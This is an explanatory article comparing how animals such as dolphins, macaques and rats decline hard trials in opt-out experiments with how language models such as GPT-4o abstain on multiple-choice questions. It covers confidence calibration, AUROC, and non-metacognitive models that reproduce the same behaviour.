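# Uncertainty Monitoring in Animals and Abstention in AI Systems

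## What does it mean to monitor one's own uncertainty?

A person, animal or machine monitors its uncertainty when it assesses how likely its own answer is to be wrong. This is part of metacognition, which psychologists who study people usually define as thinking about one's own thinking. Because animals can't put their doubts into words as people can, researchers give them a response that lets them skip a test. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) traces this method to 1995, when Smith and others let a dolphin decline hard trials in a hearing task. It has since become the most common approach to studying metacognition in other species, according to *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*. Engineers also want AI systems to be able to decline questions, since a wrong answer to a medical question usually does more harm than no answer.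 The problem in both fields is that an animal or a model that declines the right questions may be representing its own state of mind, or may only be responding well to risk in the world.

In a typical trial, a macaque monkey sees a box of lit dots on a screen and touches one symbol if the box is sparse and another if it is dense. A correct touch earns a reward, and a wrong one brings a time-out, a dull wait before the next trial. Touching a third symbol skips to the next trial without a wait. Judging the dots is the primary task, and touching the third symbol is the opt-out response (Smith's papers call it the uncertainty response). Carruthers and Williams (2019), summarising these experiments in *Comparative Metacognition*, report that most macaques opt out more often as the judgement gets harder.

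In one trial from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The options, numbered 1 to 4, were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate, and the model could reply "5" to abstain. The correct answer was Sugeno. In an earlier run without the "5" option, GPT-4o answered 63.7% of 1,000 such questions correctly. With the option, it abstained on 56.6% of the same questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly.

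Psychologists call this kind of gain a chosen-forced advantage. It means that accuracy is higher on chosen trials, which the animal took but could have declined, than on forced trials, which it could not decline. GPT-4o's advantage is 5.4 percentage points, which is small given that it declined more than half the questions. The instructions also strongly encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. Some of the abstentions may therefore reflect this warning more than doubt about the answer.

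The two trials differ in how the subject comes to use the extra response, which is important for one of the explanations below. The monkey learns over many trials, with rewards and time-outs, what its symbol does by touching it and seeing what follows, whereas the model gets the meaning of "5" from a sentence in the prompt.

### A line with a middle region

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on noisy evidence, gives the simplest model of declining. The boxes of dots range from level 1, the sparsest, to level 60, the densest. "Sparse" is the right answer up to level 30 and "dense" from level 31. The monkey's perception is noisy, so the same box looks a little sparser on some trials and denser on others, and the monkey can respond only to how the box looks.

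In an example with invented numbers, the monkey's impressions scatter around a box's true level with a standard deviation of 3. On a forced trial, the monkey needs a single boundary, or criterion, at 30.5. It touches "sparse" for impressions below the criterion and "dense" for impressions above it. For a box at level 29, the impression falls above the criterion about 31% of the time, so the monkey is right on about 69% of trials.

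When the opt-out symbol is added, the monkey uses two criteria, at 27.5 and 33.5, instead of one. It touches "sparse" when its impression is below 27.5, touches "dense" when it is above 33.5, and declines when it is in between. Shown the same level-29 box, the monkey touches "sparse" on about 31% of trials, touches "dense" on 7%, and declines on 62%. When it answers, it is right 82% of the time.

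The box never changed in this example, so the gain from 69% to 82% comes entirely from the noise. An impression far from the middle of the line is more reliable than one close to it. The monkey also declines most often where it would make the most errors, because a box at level 10 almost never produces an impression in the middle region, while a box at level 30 usually does. Moving the two criteria farther apart makes the monkey more cautious, which would make sense if the time-out were longer.

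So a chosen-forced advantage requires only noise and two well-placed criteria. This doesn't explain how the animal came to have those criteria or what they divide in its head. Smith, Shields and Washburn (2003), in *The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition*, attributed the setting of criteria to a higher-level, controlled decision process. But the same two criteria could also describe an animal that has simply learned to avoid boxes in the middle of the range.

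In *Dolphins on the Witness Stand*, Goldsmith and Koriat (2003) thought that this framework was too coarse for comparing animals with people. In their own model of human memory reports, a person retrieves some information, assesses how likely it is to be correct, and then decides whether to report it. They call the assessment "monitoring" and the decision "control". The decision depends on both the assessment and the perceived incentives, so someone with an excellent sense of what they know may still answer every question if errors carry no penalty.

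This matters when a subject fails to decline. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the model lacked a usable signal of its likely errors or had one and hardly ever acted on it.

### Confidence and two ways to score it

The output of monitoring is usually called confidence, an internal estimate of the probability that one's answer is correct. Researchers can ask a person or a language model for this estimate. With a model, they can also read the probability it assigns to the option it picks. A good confidence signal has two separate qualities, and *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) sets out the standard measure of each.

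Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. A model is well calibrated at 75% confidence if, over many questions, 75% of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. A value of 1 means confidence separates them perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

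Suppose a model answers five questions:

| Question | Confidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | right |
| B | 80% | right |
| C | 70% | wrong |
| D | 60% | right |
| E | 50% | wrong |

Its average confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by ten percentage points. (A proper check would compare the two at each level of confidence, which takes far more than five answers.) The AUROC compares each of the three right answers with each of the two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, all except D against C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

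Lowering every confidence by ten points makes the average match the accuracy, but the order of the questions stays the same and the AUROC is still 0.83. If the model instead reports 60% every time, its average again matches the accuracy, but the AUROC falls to 0.5 and the number is useless for deciding which questions to skip. That decision depends on how the model's confidence ranks the questions. If the model in the table declines its three least confident answers, it answers only two of the five questions but gets both right. Calibration matters when someone wants to set the cut-off at a meaningful level, for instance by telling a model to answer only if it is at least 80% sure.

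Measured values vary between models and tasks. Steyvers and Peters report an AUROC of 0.778 and clear overconfidence for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions. Kumaran and colleagues rescaled GPT-4o's output probabilities to improve their calibration. The remaining gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 4.6 percentage points, and the AUROC was 0.90.

The 69.1% above looks rather low given an AUROC of 0.90. If GPT-4o had answered only the 43.4% of questions on which it was most confident, and given the same answers as before, it would probably have got around nine in ten right (a rough estimate that assumes bell-shaped distributions of confidence for right and wrong answers). Part of the shortfall may come from changed answers, since the model's original pick was still its top choice among the four real options on only 82% of questions under the new prompt. But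 the model's abstentions also seem to have followed this measure of confidence fairly loosely.

None of these scores shows what the system itself represents, because a researcher can compute an AUROC from any number that tends to be higher when answers are right, even one the system doesn't use in its decisions.

### Control and representation

A monkey can be uncertain without acting on its uncertainty. On a forced trial near level 30, its impression favours neither answer, but it still has to choose one. If the screen also shows an opt-out symbol, the same uncertainty can lead the monkey to opt out. Saying that the monkey represents its uncertainty is a further claim, which means that it is in some state with a content like "I am unsure whether this box is dense".

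Carruthers and Williams think that people often don't take this step either. People who take the animals' tests say they declined because they felt unsure, but they may have worked that out afterwards by interpreting their own behaviour. Even if they were aware of their uncertainty at the time, the uncertainty itself, rather than their awareness of it, could have caused the choice.

A first-order state is about the world, for example the thought that the left-hand line is longer. A metarepresentation is about a mental state, for example the thought that one is uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer. The distinction depends on the content of the state, however sophisticated or high-level the process that produced it.

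Much of the confusion in this field comes from the prefix "meta", which can mean that one process controls another or that one process represents another. Attention controls perception, boosting some perceptions and suppressing others, but it doesn't have to represent them as perceptions. The brain even checks things a person is not attending to, in case one of them is relevant enough to deserve attention, but this only involves checking what the perceptions show, such as something moving at the edge of view. Researchers don't generally count attention as metacognition.

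However, an animal could represent a mental state without having the concept of a mental state. Carruthers and Williams give the example of someone in a forest who sees a shadowy shape and thinks "that might be dangerous." If the shape is a bear, the thought is about a bear, even though the person has not recognised it as one. Similarly, an animal might represent its own uncertainty without knowing what uncertainty is. Monkeys' lack of a theory of mind therefore does not rule out metacognition. Defenders of animal metacognition still have to show that one of the monkey's states represents another, and does not merely control it.

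The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* finds a consensus that at least some species have mechanisms for monitoring and controlling their own cognition. Researchers still disagree about whether to call these mechanisms "metacognition". Some of the dispute is about terminology, and in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers proposed dropping the term and speaking instead of executive processes, which control other processes, and metarepresentational ones.

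### Three readings of a declined trial

The most deflationary explanation is learned avoidance. Boxes of middling density have brought the monkey many time-outs and few rewards, so it becomes less inclined to touch "sparse" or "dense" when it sees one, and chooses the opt-out symbol instead. On this associative account, the monkey assesses nothing about the present trial. It reacts to a kind of stimulus with a bad history, as it might avoid a food that once made it ill. This requires the monkey to link particular stimuli and responses to their outcomes, so experimenters can test the account by preventing the monkey from making those links.

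Carruthers and Williams reject learned avoidance as too simple an explanation for monkeys, and explain declining as a response to a first-order estimate of risk. The monkey considers touching "dense", expects that this will probably lead to a time-out, finds that unappealing, and prefers to move on to the next trial. This takes foresight and flexible decision-making, but every thought involved is about touches, rewards and waits. Carruthers gives a similar account of tests in which a monkey must remember a picture. A person might explain afterwards that they took the test because they could recall the picture. But they could have been following the rule "take the test only if a certain picture was on the screen earlier", which is about the picture and not about remembering it.

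On the metarepresentational reading, the monkey declines because it registers that it does not know. In Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?*, the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming attributes to Smith the inference that the dolphin must recognise an absence of knowledge to decline at the right moments. Smith, Jackson and Church argue for something close to this with the example of a person in the shower who wonders whether the phone is ringing. The person says "I don't know if the phone is ringing", which is a statement about themselves, rather than reporting a special, in-between kind of sound. I think the example is a better argument against learned avoidance than for metarepresentation, since the person could equally well think "that may or may not be the phone", which is a thought about the phone.

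The choice between these readings matters because of higher-order theories of consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, these theories hold that a mental state is conscious only when the system also has a higher-order representation of that state. If declining required metarepresentation, it would be evidence of what these theories require, in animals and perhaps in machines. Butlin et al. (2023) have already drawn on such theories for a list of properties to look for in AI systems.

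All three readings also apply to GPT-4o's "5" answers. Under the learned-avoidance reading, the model would have learned in training to decline questions with a certain topic or wording. The first-order reading requires only that "5" wins because no option gets a high probability. Metarepresentation would require the model to have an internal representation of its own lack of an answer. Steyvers and Peters note that human confidence is usually thought to rest on a separate, second-order evaluation of the states that led to the answer, and that language models may not make such an evaluation unless designed or prompted to.

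## What do animals do when they may decline a trial?

In 1995, Smith and others tested a bottlenose dolphin called Natua. On half the trials he heard a tone of exactly 2,100 Hz, and the correct response was to press the left paddle. On the other half he heard a lower tone, from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz, and the correct response was to press the right paddle. Correct responses earned food and errors brought a time-out. Once Natua had learned this, the experimenters added a third paddle between the other two. Pressing it earned no food in itself, but it cancelled the trial and started an easy one, with a 1,200 Hz tone that he always got right.

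Smith and colleagues put Natua's threshold, the pitch at which he switched from mostly answering "low" to mostly answering "high", at about 2,080 Hz. He seldom declined tones far below that. Near 2,085 Hz, roughly an eighth of a semitone below the high tone, he had little reason to prefer either paddle, and he declined most often there. He declined less often at 2,099 Hz, where he mostly pressed the "high" paddle and so was mostly wrong. That tone must have sounded to him just like the 2,100 Hz high tone, which came on half of all trials, so "high" was a sensible bet.

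Natua also swam more slowly on hard trials, and waggled his head or moved his jaw. On easy trials he sometimes swam to the paddles so fast that his bow wave soaked the electronics. Observers who did not know the tone's pitch rated these behaviours, and most of the ratings reflected a single factor of hesitation, which rose and fell with pitch much as his opt-outs did. Nobody had trained him to hesitate, so this is some evidence that he was not just giving a third response to a third kind of tone.

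The hesitation also suggests a simpler explanation for the opt-outs. Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), points out that animals often dither when they don't know how to respond, without necessarily knowing that they don't know. An animal could learn to decline whenever it dithers. Allritz, McEwen and Call (2021), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*, found that three chimpanzees' hands wavered more between pictures on a touchscreen as the choices got harder. They argue that an animal that used its own wavering to decide what to do next might count as metacognitive, since people's confidence also draws on such cues. Their chimpanzees had no opt-out response, so the experiment could not show whether they used their wavering this way.

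Hampton calls a cue public if an observer could use it as well as the animal can, and private if only the animal has access to it. A friend can predict about as well as you can whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, but only you can check whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. The pitch of Natua's tones was a public cue, since anyone with a frequency meter could have used it to predict his opt-outs. Tones near his threshold had also brought him many time-outs, so learned avoidance could explain his opt-outs.

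Density could serve as the same kind of cue when monkeys judge whether a box of dots is sparse or dense. In a 1997 experiment, Shields, Smith and Washburn therefore showed two rhesus monkeys two boxes at once and had them judge whether the boxes were equally dense. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) explain in *Animal Metacognition* that the experimenters mixed several overall levels of density, so that no particular level meant a hard trial. The experimenters also kept adjusting the difference between the boxes to stay near the limit of what each monkey could see. The monkeys still declined most often at the boundary between "same" and "different". Six people produced nearly identical curves on the same task, with a correlation of 0.98 between the species.

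That correlation doesn't show that people and monkeys produce the curves by the same means, because noisy perception and two criteria will produce curves of this shape in almost any system. The ratio between the two densities is also a public cue, though a more abstract one than pitch. Smith and colleagues think the abstraction matters, because a monkey that is unsure about a relation is doing something more sophisticated than avoiding an unpleasant stimulus. The abstraction makes crude learned avoidance less plausible, but it doesn't show that the monkey monitors anything private.

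### Choosing before the test appears

How hard a memory test is depends partly on how well the animal remembers. Hampton used this in a 2001 experiment with rhesus monkeys that came to be considered the gold standard in the field, according to Crystal (2019) in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*. A monkey saw a clip-art picture on a touchscreen and, after a delay, could touch one symbol to take a test or another to decline it. In the test, it had to find the earlier picture among others. It got a preferred food if it was right and nothing if it was wrong, while declining always brought a less preferred food. On some trials the monkey had to take the test, and on the others it had to choose before the test pictures appeared.

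A monkey that can tell whether it remembers the picture should decline more often after a longer wait, because it will have forgotten the picture more often. It should also benefit more from being able to decline, because there are more forgotten pictures to avoid. Crystal reproduces data from one monkey that showed both patterns. As the wait grew longer, its accuracy fell much less on trials it chose to take than on forced trials.

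The increase in declining doesn't prove much by itself. Eaton, Billette and Vonk (2020), in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, note that a monkey could simply learn to decline after long waits, when the certain food is the better option. But this rule can't explain a chosen-forced advantage among trials with the same wait. Something else must have distinguished the tests the monkey took from those it declined. It can't have been the pictures, because each of them served equally often as the right answer and as a wrong one. The obvious candidate is the strength of the memory. Hampton also mentions more mundane candidates, such as a noise in the room, an itch or grooming, any of which could distract the monkey from the picture and then act as a cue to decline.

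Hampton also included trials on which no picture appeared before the wait, so there was nothing to remember. The monkeys declined these far more often than normal trials with an equally long wait. Smith and colleagues conclude that the monkeys "knew they did not know". That seems too strong, because the monkeys could see that no picture had appeared. Carruthers's rule about earlier pictures would lead to the same choice. The trials without a picture do show that the length of the wait was not the monkeys' only cue. The advantage at a fixed wait is better evidence that they were sensitive to weak memories. Shea and Heyes (2009) more cautiously say the result suggests that "at least one rhesus macaque" can use metamemory, or knowledge of its own memory, to predict its own success.

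Hampton's group later extended the method to memory for order. In Templer, Brown and Hampton's *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (2018), monkeys saw a list of pictures and then had to judge which of two had come first. Both pictures had been on the list, so the monkeys couldn't tell an easy test from a hard one just by whether they recognised them. On two-thirds of trials they could touch a tick to take the test or a thumbs-down to decline it, and on the other third they had to take it. Monkeys that declined had to touch a red bar to get a single food pellet, and the experimenters set the number of touches separately for each animal. The monkeys declined selectively here too.

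### Rats and the price of declining

Foote and Crystal adapted Hampton's design for rats in 2007. A rat heard a noise that was either short (2 to 3.62 seconds) or long (4.42 to 8 seconds), then poked its nose into one of two lit holes. One hole brought out a "short" lever and a "long" lever, and pressing the correct one earned six food pellets. The other hole let the rat skip the test and get three pellets. On forced trials, only the hole that led to the test lit up.

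The rats declined more often as the noise's duration approached the middle of the range, around four seconds. Accuracy also fell towards the middle, and more steeply on forced trials than on trials the rats chose to take. Crystal shows this pattern in the curves of three rats and in their average.

The result is puzzling because a rat that wanted as many pellets per trial as possible had no reason to decline. A rat that guessed would be right half the time and earn three pellets on average, the same as it got for declining. With even a slight idea of the answer, it would earn more on average by taking the test. Rats may prefer guaranteed food to a gamble, or they may want to avoid the time and effort of a test, and either preference would affect the hardest trials most. Even so, something in the rat must vary with the difficulty of the noise.

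Crystal first took these data as a sign that a non-primate animal could know its own cognitive state. He became much more doubtful after learning models without metacognition were found to be able to produce the same two patterns.

Animals that get food for declining may decline for the food rather than because the trial is hard. Natua's easy next trial raises the same concern, though less strongly. Beran and others removed the incentive in a 2006 experiment in which two rhesus monkeys judged whether a display had more or fewer dots than a central number. Declining brought neither food nor an easy trial, just the next trial at random. The central number varied between three and seven from session to session, and the monkeys made the most errors, and declined most often, when the number of dots was close to it. So rhesus monkeys, at least, can decline hard trials without being rewarded for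 it.

### Betting after the answer

In a 2007 experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace, monkeys answered first and then bet on their answer. A monkey saw six pictures on a touchscreen, then nine pictures together, only one of which had been among the six. It touched the one it took to be familiar, then chose between two icons that amounted to a high and a low bet. According to Eaton and colleagues, a high bet earned a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while a low bet earned a small reward either way. The monkeys bet high more often after right answers than after wrong ones. In a later experiment by Morgan and others, monkeys could lose a lot if they bet high and answered wrong. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, they generally bet sensibly both before and after the memory test.

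The timing of the choice affects which other explanations remain possible. Natua could see all three paddles at once, and the monkeys in the same-different task also had all their responses available together. Hampton thinks that what he calls response competition could therefore explain why they declined. Suppose a monkey always has a weak tendency to touch the opt-out symbol. On an easy trial, a strong tendency to touch "dense" wins immediately. On a hard trial, neither answer attracts the monkey much, so it delays, and the weak tendency to opt out wins. This monkey will decline mostly hard trials without assessing its chances of being right.

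If the animal chooses whether to take the test before seeing the possible answers, as Hampton's monkeys and the rats did, no answer is available to compete with declining, and the animal can't use its hesitation over the answers as a cue. Having the animal bet after it answers also removes the competition, but by then it has the experience of answering to draw on. Animals tend to be slower when they are wrong, so a monkey could bet low whenever its answer took a long time, using a cue that an observer could also measure.

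Monkeys seem to use different information depending on when they decide whether to take a test. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes an experiment by Brown and others in which rhesus monkeys could decline a four-choice memory test. They were less accurate when they had to decide before the test than when the test was in view. This may be because a monkey deciding beforehand has only what it is holding in mind, whereas during the test it can also notice that one of the pictures looks familiar.

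Nasrini, Dove-VanWormer and Hampton (2025), in *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, separated familiarity from working memory. Their working-memory condition repeated only four pictures. All four would soon have been familiar, so the monkey had to keep the latest one in mind. The experimenters also adjusted the difficulty after 120-trial sessions, lengthening the wait by four seconds if the monkey got more than 70% correct and shortening it by two seconds if it got less than 45% correct. An experiment on declining needs many right and many wrong answers, since a monkey that never errs has nothing to gain by opting out.

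In 2009, Hampton thought that public cues and response competition might account for most or all of the animal results. He later wrote that some of the metacognition in animals appears to rest on introspection of private mental states (Hampton, 2019). The experiments that let an animal decline before the test best support this change, because they leave it with the fewest public cues.

### Pigeons

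By the late 2000s, researchers had two standard criteria for metacognition in animals: the animal declines more often as the task gets harder, and it is more accurate on trials it chooses to take than on trials it is forced to take. *Metacognition in animals* (Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti, 2009) reports that researchers had used these criteria to credit rhesus monkeys, dolphins and rats with metacognition, but apparently not pigeons.

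Inman and Shettleworth (1999) reported some signs of metamemory in pigeons. However, their first experiment offered the memory test and the option to decline it at the same time, which allows for response competition. Sole, Shettleworth and Bennett (2003) and Sutton and Shettleworth (2008) then failed to find these signs reliably, even though the pigeons in the 2008 experiments got food for declining. Shettleworth and her colleagues concluded that pigeons either lack metamemory or have such difficulty showing it that experimenters can hardly detect it.

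Smith and colleagues argue from the pigeons' failure to decline selectively that monkeys that succeed must be doing something other than learning which stimuli and responses lead to food. Pigeons are very good at such learning, so they should have managed easily if it were enough. Crystal replies that failing to find an ability in a species does not show that the species lacks it, and that better methods may yet change the conclusion. Capuchin monkeys, for example, hardly used an opt-out response until experimenters changed the risks.

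The pigeon results count against the idea that any good learner will decline selectively once declining earns food. They are weaker evidence about whether pigeons can detect a weak memory, because a small change in the payoffs can make declining worthwhile or pointless, as the rats' pellets illustrate, and a pigeon that prefers risk might take the test however little it remembered.

### Which species, and how many animals?

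Much of the evidence on other species comes from a different kind of test, in which the animal can look for information instead of declining. In the tubes task, which Call and Carpenter introduced in 2001, an experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, sometimes in view of the animal and sometimes behind a screen. Apes look into the tubes more often when they haven't seen where the food went. They look less often when they can hear the food rattle in its tube.

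Response competition is a problem here too, since an animal that knows where the food is may grab it before looking. If so, better food should make the animal grab sooner and look less. When Call tested this with apes, they looked more when the food was better. This counts against response competition, although the apes may also have looked because they enjoyed seeing the food.

*Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a December 2024 review, rates the evidence for each primate species. "High" means success with several methods and proper controls, and "low" means few or no positive results. "Moderate" can mean mixed results or success with only one method, so bonobos may rank below chimpanzees only because researchers have tested them in fewer ways.

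| Species | Main evidence | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rhesus macaques | Opt-out responses, bets, looking for information | High |
| Chimpanzees | Tubes task; moving to collect food before feedback | High |
| Orangutans and gorillas | Tubes task; choosing a small, certain reward | High |
| Bonobos, lion-tailed macaques and Japanese macaques | Tubes task | Moderate |
| Guinea baboons | Looking for information on a computer | Moderate |
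| Tufted capuchins | Several methods, with mixed results | Moderate |
| Three species of lemur | Tubes task | Low |

In the chimpanzees' second test, food came out away from the computer, and they lost it if they didn't get there in time. They set off before any feedback more often when they had answered correctly. Orangutans and gorillas could try to remember which cup hid two grapes or take one grape from a safe cup. With three or more cups, a blind guess yields at most two-thirds of a grape on average, so declining is better than guessing, unlike in the rats' task. Both species tended to take the safe grape when they didn't know where the two grapes were. But when they had to decide before the memory test, only one orangutan and one gorilla still showed this tendency.

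The evidence outside primates is patchy. Western scrub jays looked into tubes more often when they had reason to be unsure where the food was. *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* (2023) adds to the evidence that rats seek information when they need it. Its rats looked behind them much more often in a task that required it than in one that didn't. Ten dogs rarely checked a see-through window before choosing a box, but dogs in a larger sample looked through a gap in a fence more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. The only arctic fox in the literature, a 13-year-old, looked no more often when he needed the information. Eaton and colleagues, who tested him, still consider foxes good candidates because they have to remember where they have buried food.

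Most of these studies tested only a few animals. The dolphin evidence comes from Natua alone, the same-different result from two monkeys, and Crystal's curves from three rats. Rosati and Santos, however, tested groups of untrained wild rhesus macaques, giving each monkey a single trial. The monkeys tended to check the tubes when they hadn't seen the food go in, though the experiment could not rule out response competition as an explanation.

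One animal is enough to show that a species can do something, provided that the experiment rules out other explanations, but it takes many more to show that a species can't, or that one species does it better than another. Methods also differ between species. Macaques usually get long training on computers, while apes get a few trials with tubes or cups. Individuals within a species also vary a great deal, and some people never use the opt-out response.

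## Can learning from reward alone produce the same behaviour?

An animal could decline the trials it would probably get wrong without sensing its own uncertainty. Hampton sorted the possible causes of this behaviour into four classes. The animal could learn that certain stimuli, or conditions such as a long wait, rarely lead to food. It could use its own behaviour, such as wavering or a slow response, as a cue. It could opt out because its tendency to do so is stronger than the competing tendencies to answer. Or it could introspect, which for Hampton means using a private mental state, such as a weak memory, as the cue.

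Experimenters can check for the simpler causes. If Natua the dolphin had only learned to avoid tones near 2,085 Hz, he would have to learn again when to decline if the high tone became 3,100 Hz. Making the animal choose before it sees the test removes both hesitation over the answers and competition from them. There is no direct test for introspection. Hampton would infer it only by excluding the other causes, and he doubts that his list of them is complete. He applied it to the main experiments as follows:

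| Experiment | Stimuli or conditions | Animal's own behaviour | Competing responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natua's tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys judging dot density | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys remembering a list of shapes | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Apes and monkeys looking into tubes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Rats judging noises | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |
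| Monkeys betting after they answer | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Monkeys choosing before a memory test | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |

In the 1998 experiment with shapes, two monkeys saw four polygons in a row and then had to judge whether a test polygon had been among them. They remembered the first and last polygons best, and declined more often when the test polygon came from the middle of the list. Any polygon could appear in any position, so its appearance gave no clue to its position. But one monkey, Baker, also declined many trials in which the test polygon had not been on the list, although he was very accurate on those. Hampton suspects that Baker may have been slow to reject unfamiliar polygons and declined whenever he was slow.

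Hampton's group later tested several of these explanations in studies of monkeys' memory. *Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) reports that the group found no evidence that the monkeys relied on their own behaviour, their posture or competition between responses, and found consistent evidence for metacognition. However, testing cues one at a time can miss an explanation in which the opt-out response needs no cue of its own.

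### A constant pull towards the opt-out

In 2008, Smith and others built a model of this kind for the rats that judged noises. Each response has a strength, which is the animal's tendency to make it, and the rat makes the strongest response. "Short" is strongest for the shortest noise, and its strength falls off exponentially as a noise sounds less like that one. "Long" falls off in the same way from the longest noise. Declining has a constant low strength because it earns the same food whatever the noise was.

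If a noise seems to lie a distance d from the nearer of the two extremes, the answer for that extreme has strength e^(−sd), where s sets how steeply strength falls with distance. If opting out has strength T, the rat declines when e^(−sd) is smaller than T, which happens when d is greater than −ln(T)/s.

For example, if the shortest noise is at level 0, the longest is at level 70, s is 0.1 and T is 0.11, an answer's strength falls to T at a distance of about 22. The rat therefore declines any noise that seems to lie between levels 22 and 48. These criteria are like those in the earlier example with dots, and noisy hearing again produces a chosen-forced advantage. If the rat's impressions of a noise's level scatter with a standard deviation of 18, it classifies a noise at level 30 correctly on 61% of forced trials and 67% of chosen ones.

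This undermined the standard test for metacognition. In 1999, Inman and Shettleworth had argued that an animal without metacognition would be equally accurate on chosen and forced trials. That would be true if its choices depended only on the actual stimulus, but an animal responds to its impression of the stimulus, which varies from trial to trial. It can favour trials where its impression is far from the boundary, and so more reliable, without knowing that its hearing is noisy.

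Crystal and Foote, who ran the rat experiment, accept in their 2009 article *Metacognition in animals* that this model can explain their data. They also think it weakens the case for metacognition from experiments that change the stimuli. A constant tendency to opt out isn't linked to any stimulus, so the animal can carry it over to a new task and only has to learn the new answers.

Crystal and Foote extend the model to Hampton's 2001 memory experiment by replacing distance with the fading of a memory. After a long wait, the memory gives little strength to any answer, so the opt-out is the strongest response. On trials without a picture, the most recent memory comes from the trial before and has had even longer to fade. This explanation works, but it relies on the strength of the monkey's own memory, which is also the private cue Hampton had in mind. The disagreement is then mostly about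 whether using that cue counts as metacognition.

### Six pellets or three

The 2008 model doesn't explain why the opt-out should have a particular strength. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti give a reason in *Metacognition in animals: how do we know that they know?*, also from 2009. In their behavioural economic model, a simulated rat hears a noise imprecisely and learns how much food each response brings on average when a noise sounds like that. It then makes the response with the highest expected payoff.

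Let p be the probability that the rat's best guess is right, given how long the noise seemed to last. Answering yields 6p pellets on average and declining yields three, so answering is better when p is above 0.5. With two possible answers, p is never below 0.5, so a rat that cares only about the number of pellets has no reason to decline.

The model explains why real rats decline by assuming that they dislike risk. Many animals prefer a fixed amount of food to a variable amount with the same average, as if each extra pellet were worth less than the one before. In the model, A pellets have a subjective value of A^c, and a c below 1 means that the animal avoids risk. The rat now answers when

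p × 6^c > 3^c, which simplifies to p > 0.5^c.

The size of the rewards cancels out, and only the ratio between them matters. With c = 1 the threshold is 0.5, as before. Jozefowiez and colleagues got the best fit to the rats with c = 0.46, and 0.5^0.46 is about 0.73. At that value, six pellets are worth only about 1.4 times as much as three, so the rat gives up the certain food only when it has nearly three chances in four of being right. (Chow's rule, a classic rule for when a classifier should decline, also sets a minimum probability of being right.)

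They also estimated the noise in the rats' hearing, as a standard deviation of 0.38 in the logarithm of the duration. With both values, the simulated rat declines whenever a noise seems to last between about 3.1 and 5.1 seconds. Working this through for the four short noises gives these predictions, and the four long noises mirror them:

| Length of noise | Declined | Accuracy on forced trials | Accuracy on chosen trials |
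| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | 11% | 97% | 99% |
| 2.44 seconds | 23% | 90% | 97% |
| 2.97 seconds | 37% | 78% | 88% |
| 3.62 seconds | 47% | 60% | 66% |

The simulated rat passes both standard tests for metacognition. It declines hard noises more often, and it is more accurate when it chooses to answer than when it has to. It does better than the real rats on the second test, since its accuracy advantage appears at every duration and is largest at 2.97 seconds, while theirs appeared only on the hardest noises. The real rats also declined the easiest noises more often than the model predicts.

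Jozefowiez and colleagues are right that a model without metacognition can pass the usual tests, and they consider this misfit irrelevant to that point. But it matters if the model is meant to explain what the rats did. They set the noise to match accuracy on forced trials, and c to match how often the rats declined. That left only accuracy on chosen trials to predict, and the model got its pattern wrong. The value of c also needs independent support. To test it, experimenters could offer the same rats a choice between three certain pellets and a known chance of six. If the model is right, the rats should start to prefer the gamble when the chance reaches about 73%.

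It is also debatable how free of monitoring this model is. The expected payoff of answering is p times a constant, so a rat that tracks the payoff also tracks its chance of being right. But the model doesn't require the rat to represent that chance as a fact about itself.

The model did less well on memory tests, which it simulated by making the remembered stimulus noisier as the wait got longer. The simulated animal declined more often as the wait grew, but after still longer waits it declined less often, unlike Hampton's monkeys. Its criteria stayed the same for every wait, and a very noisy memory often falls well outside the region between them, so the animal answers and is often wrong. Jozefowiez and colleagues corrected this by letting the animal learn separate payoffs for each length of wait, which makes it more cautious after long ones.

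The revised model declines more often after longer waits and is more accurate on tests it chooses than on tests it is forced to take. It also suggests why pigeons decline more after long waits without being more accurate on the tests they choose: they may be responding to the length of the wait and ignoring the state of their memory. But Hampton's monkeys had only 100 trials with the full range of waits, which seems too few to learn a separate payoff for each wait. Jozefowiez and colleagues reply that the monkeys had already trained extensively with two waits, and that one monkey seemed to respond only to the length of the wait.

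### Opting out without a reward

Smith and others concluded from their 2008 model that experimenters should not give food for declining. Jozefowiez and colleagues find this advice puzzling. Suppose a quiz pays $100 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining. You should always guess, even if you know that you don't know the answer.

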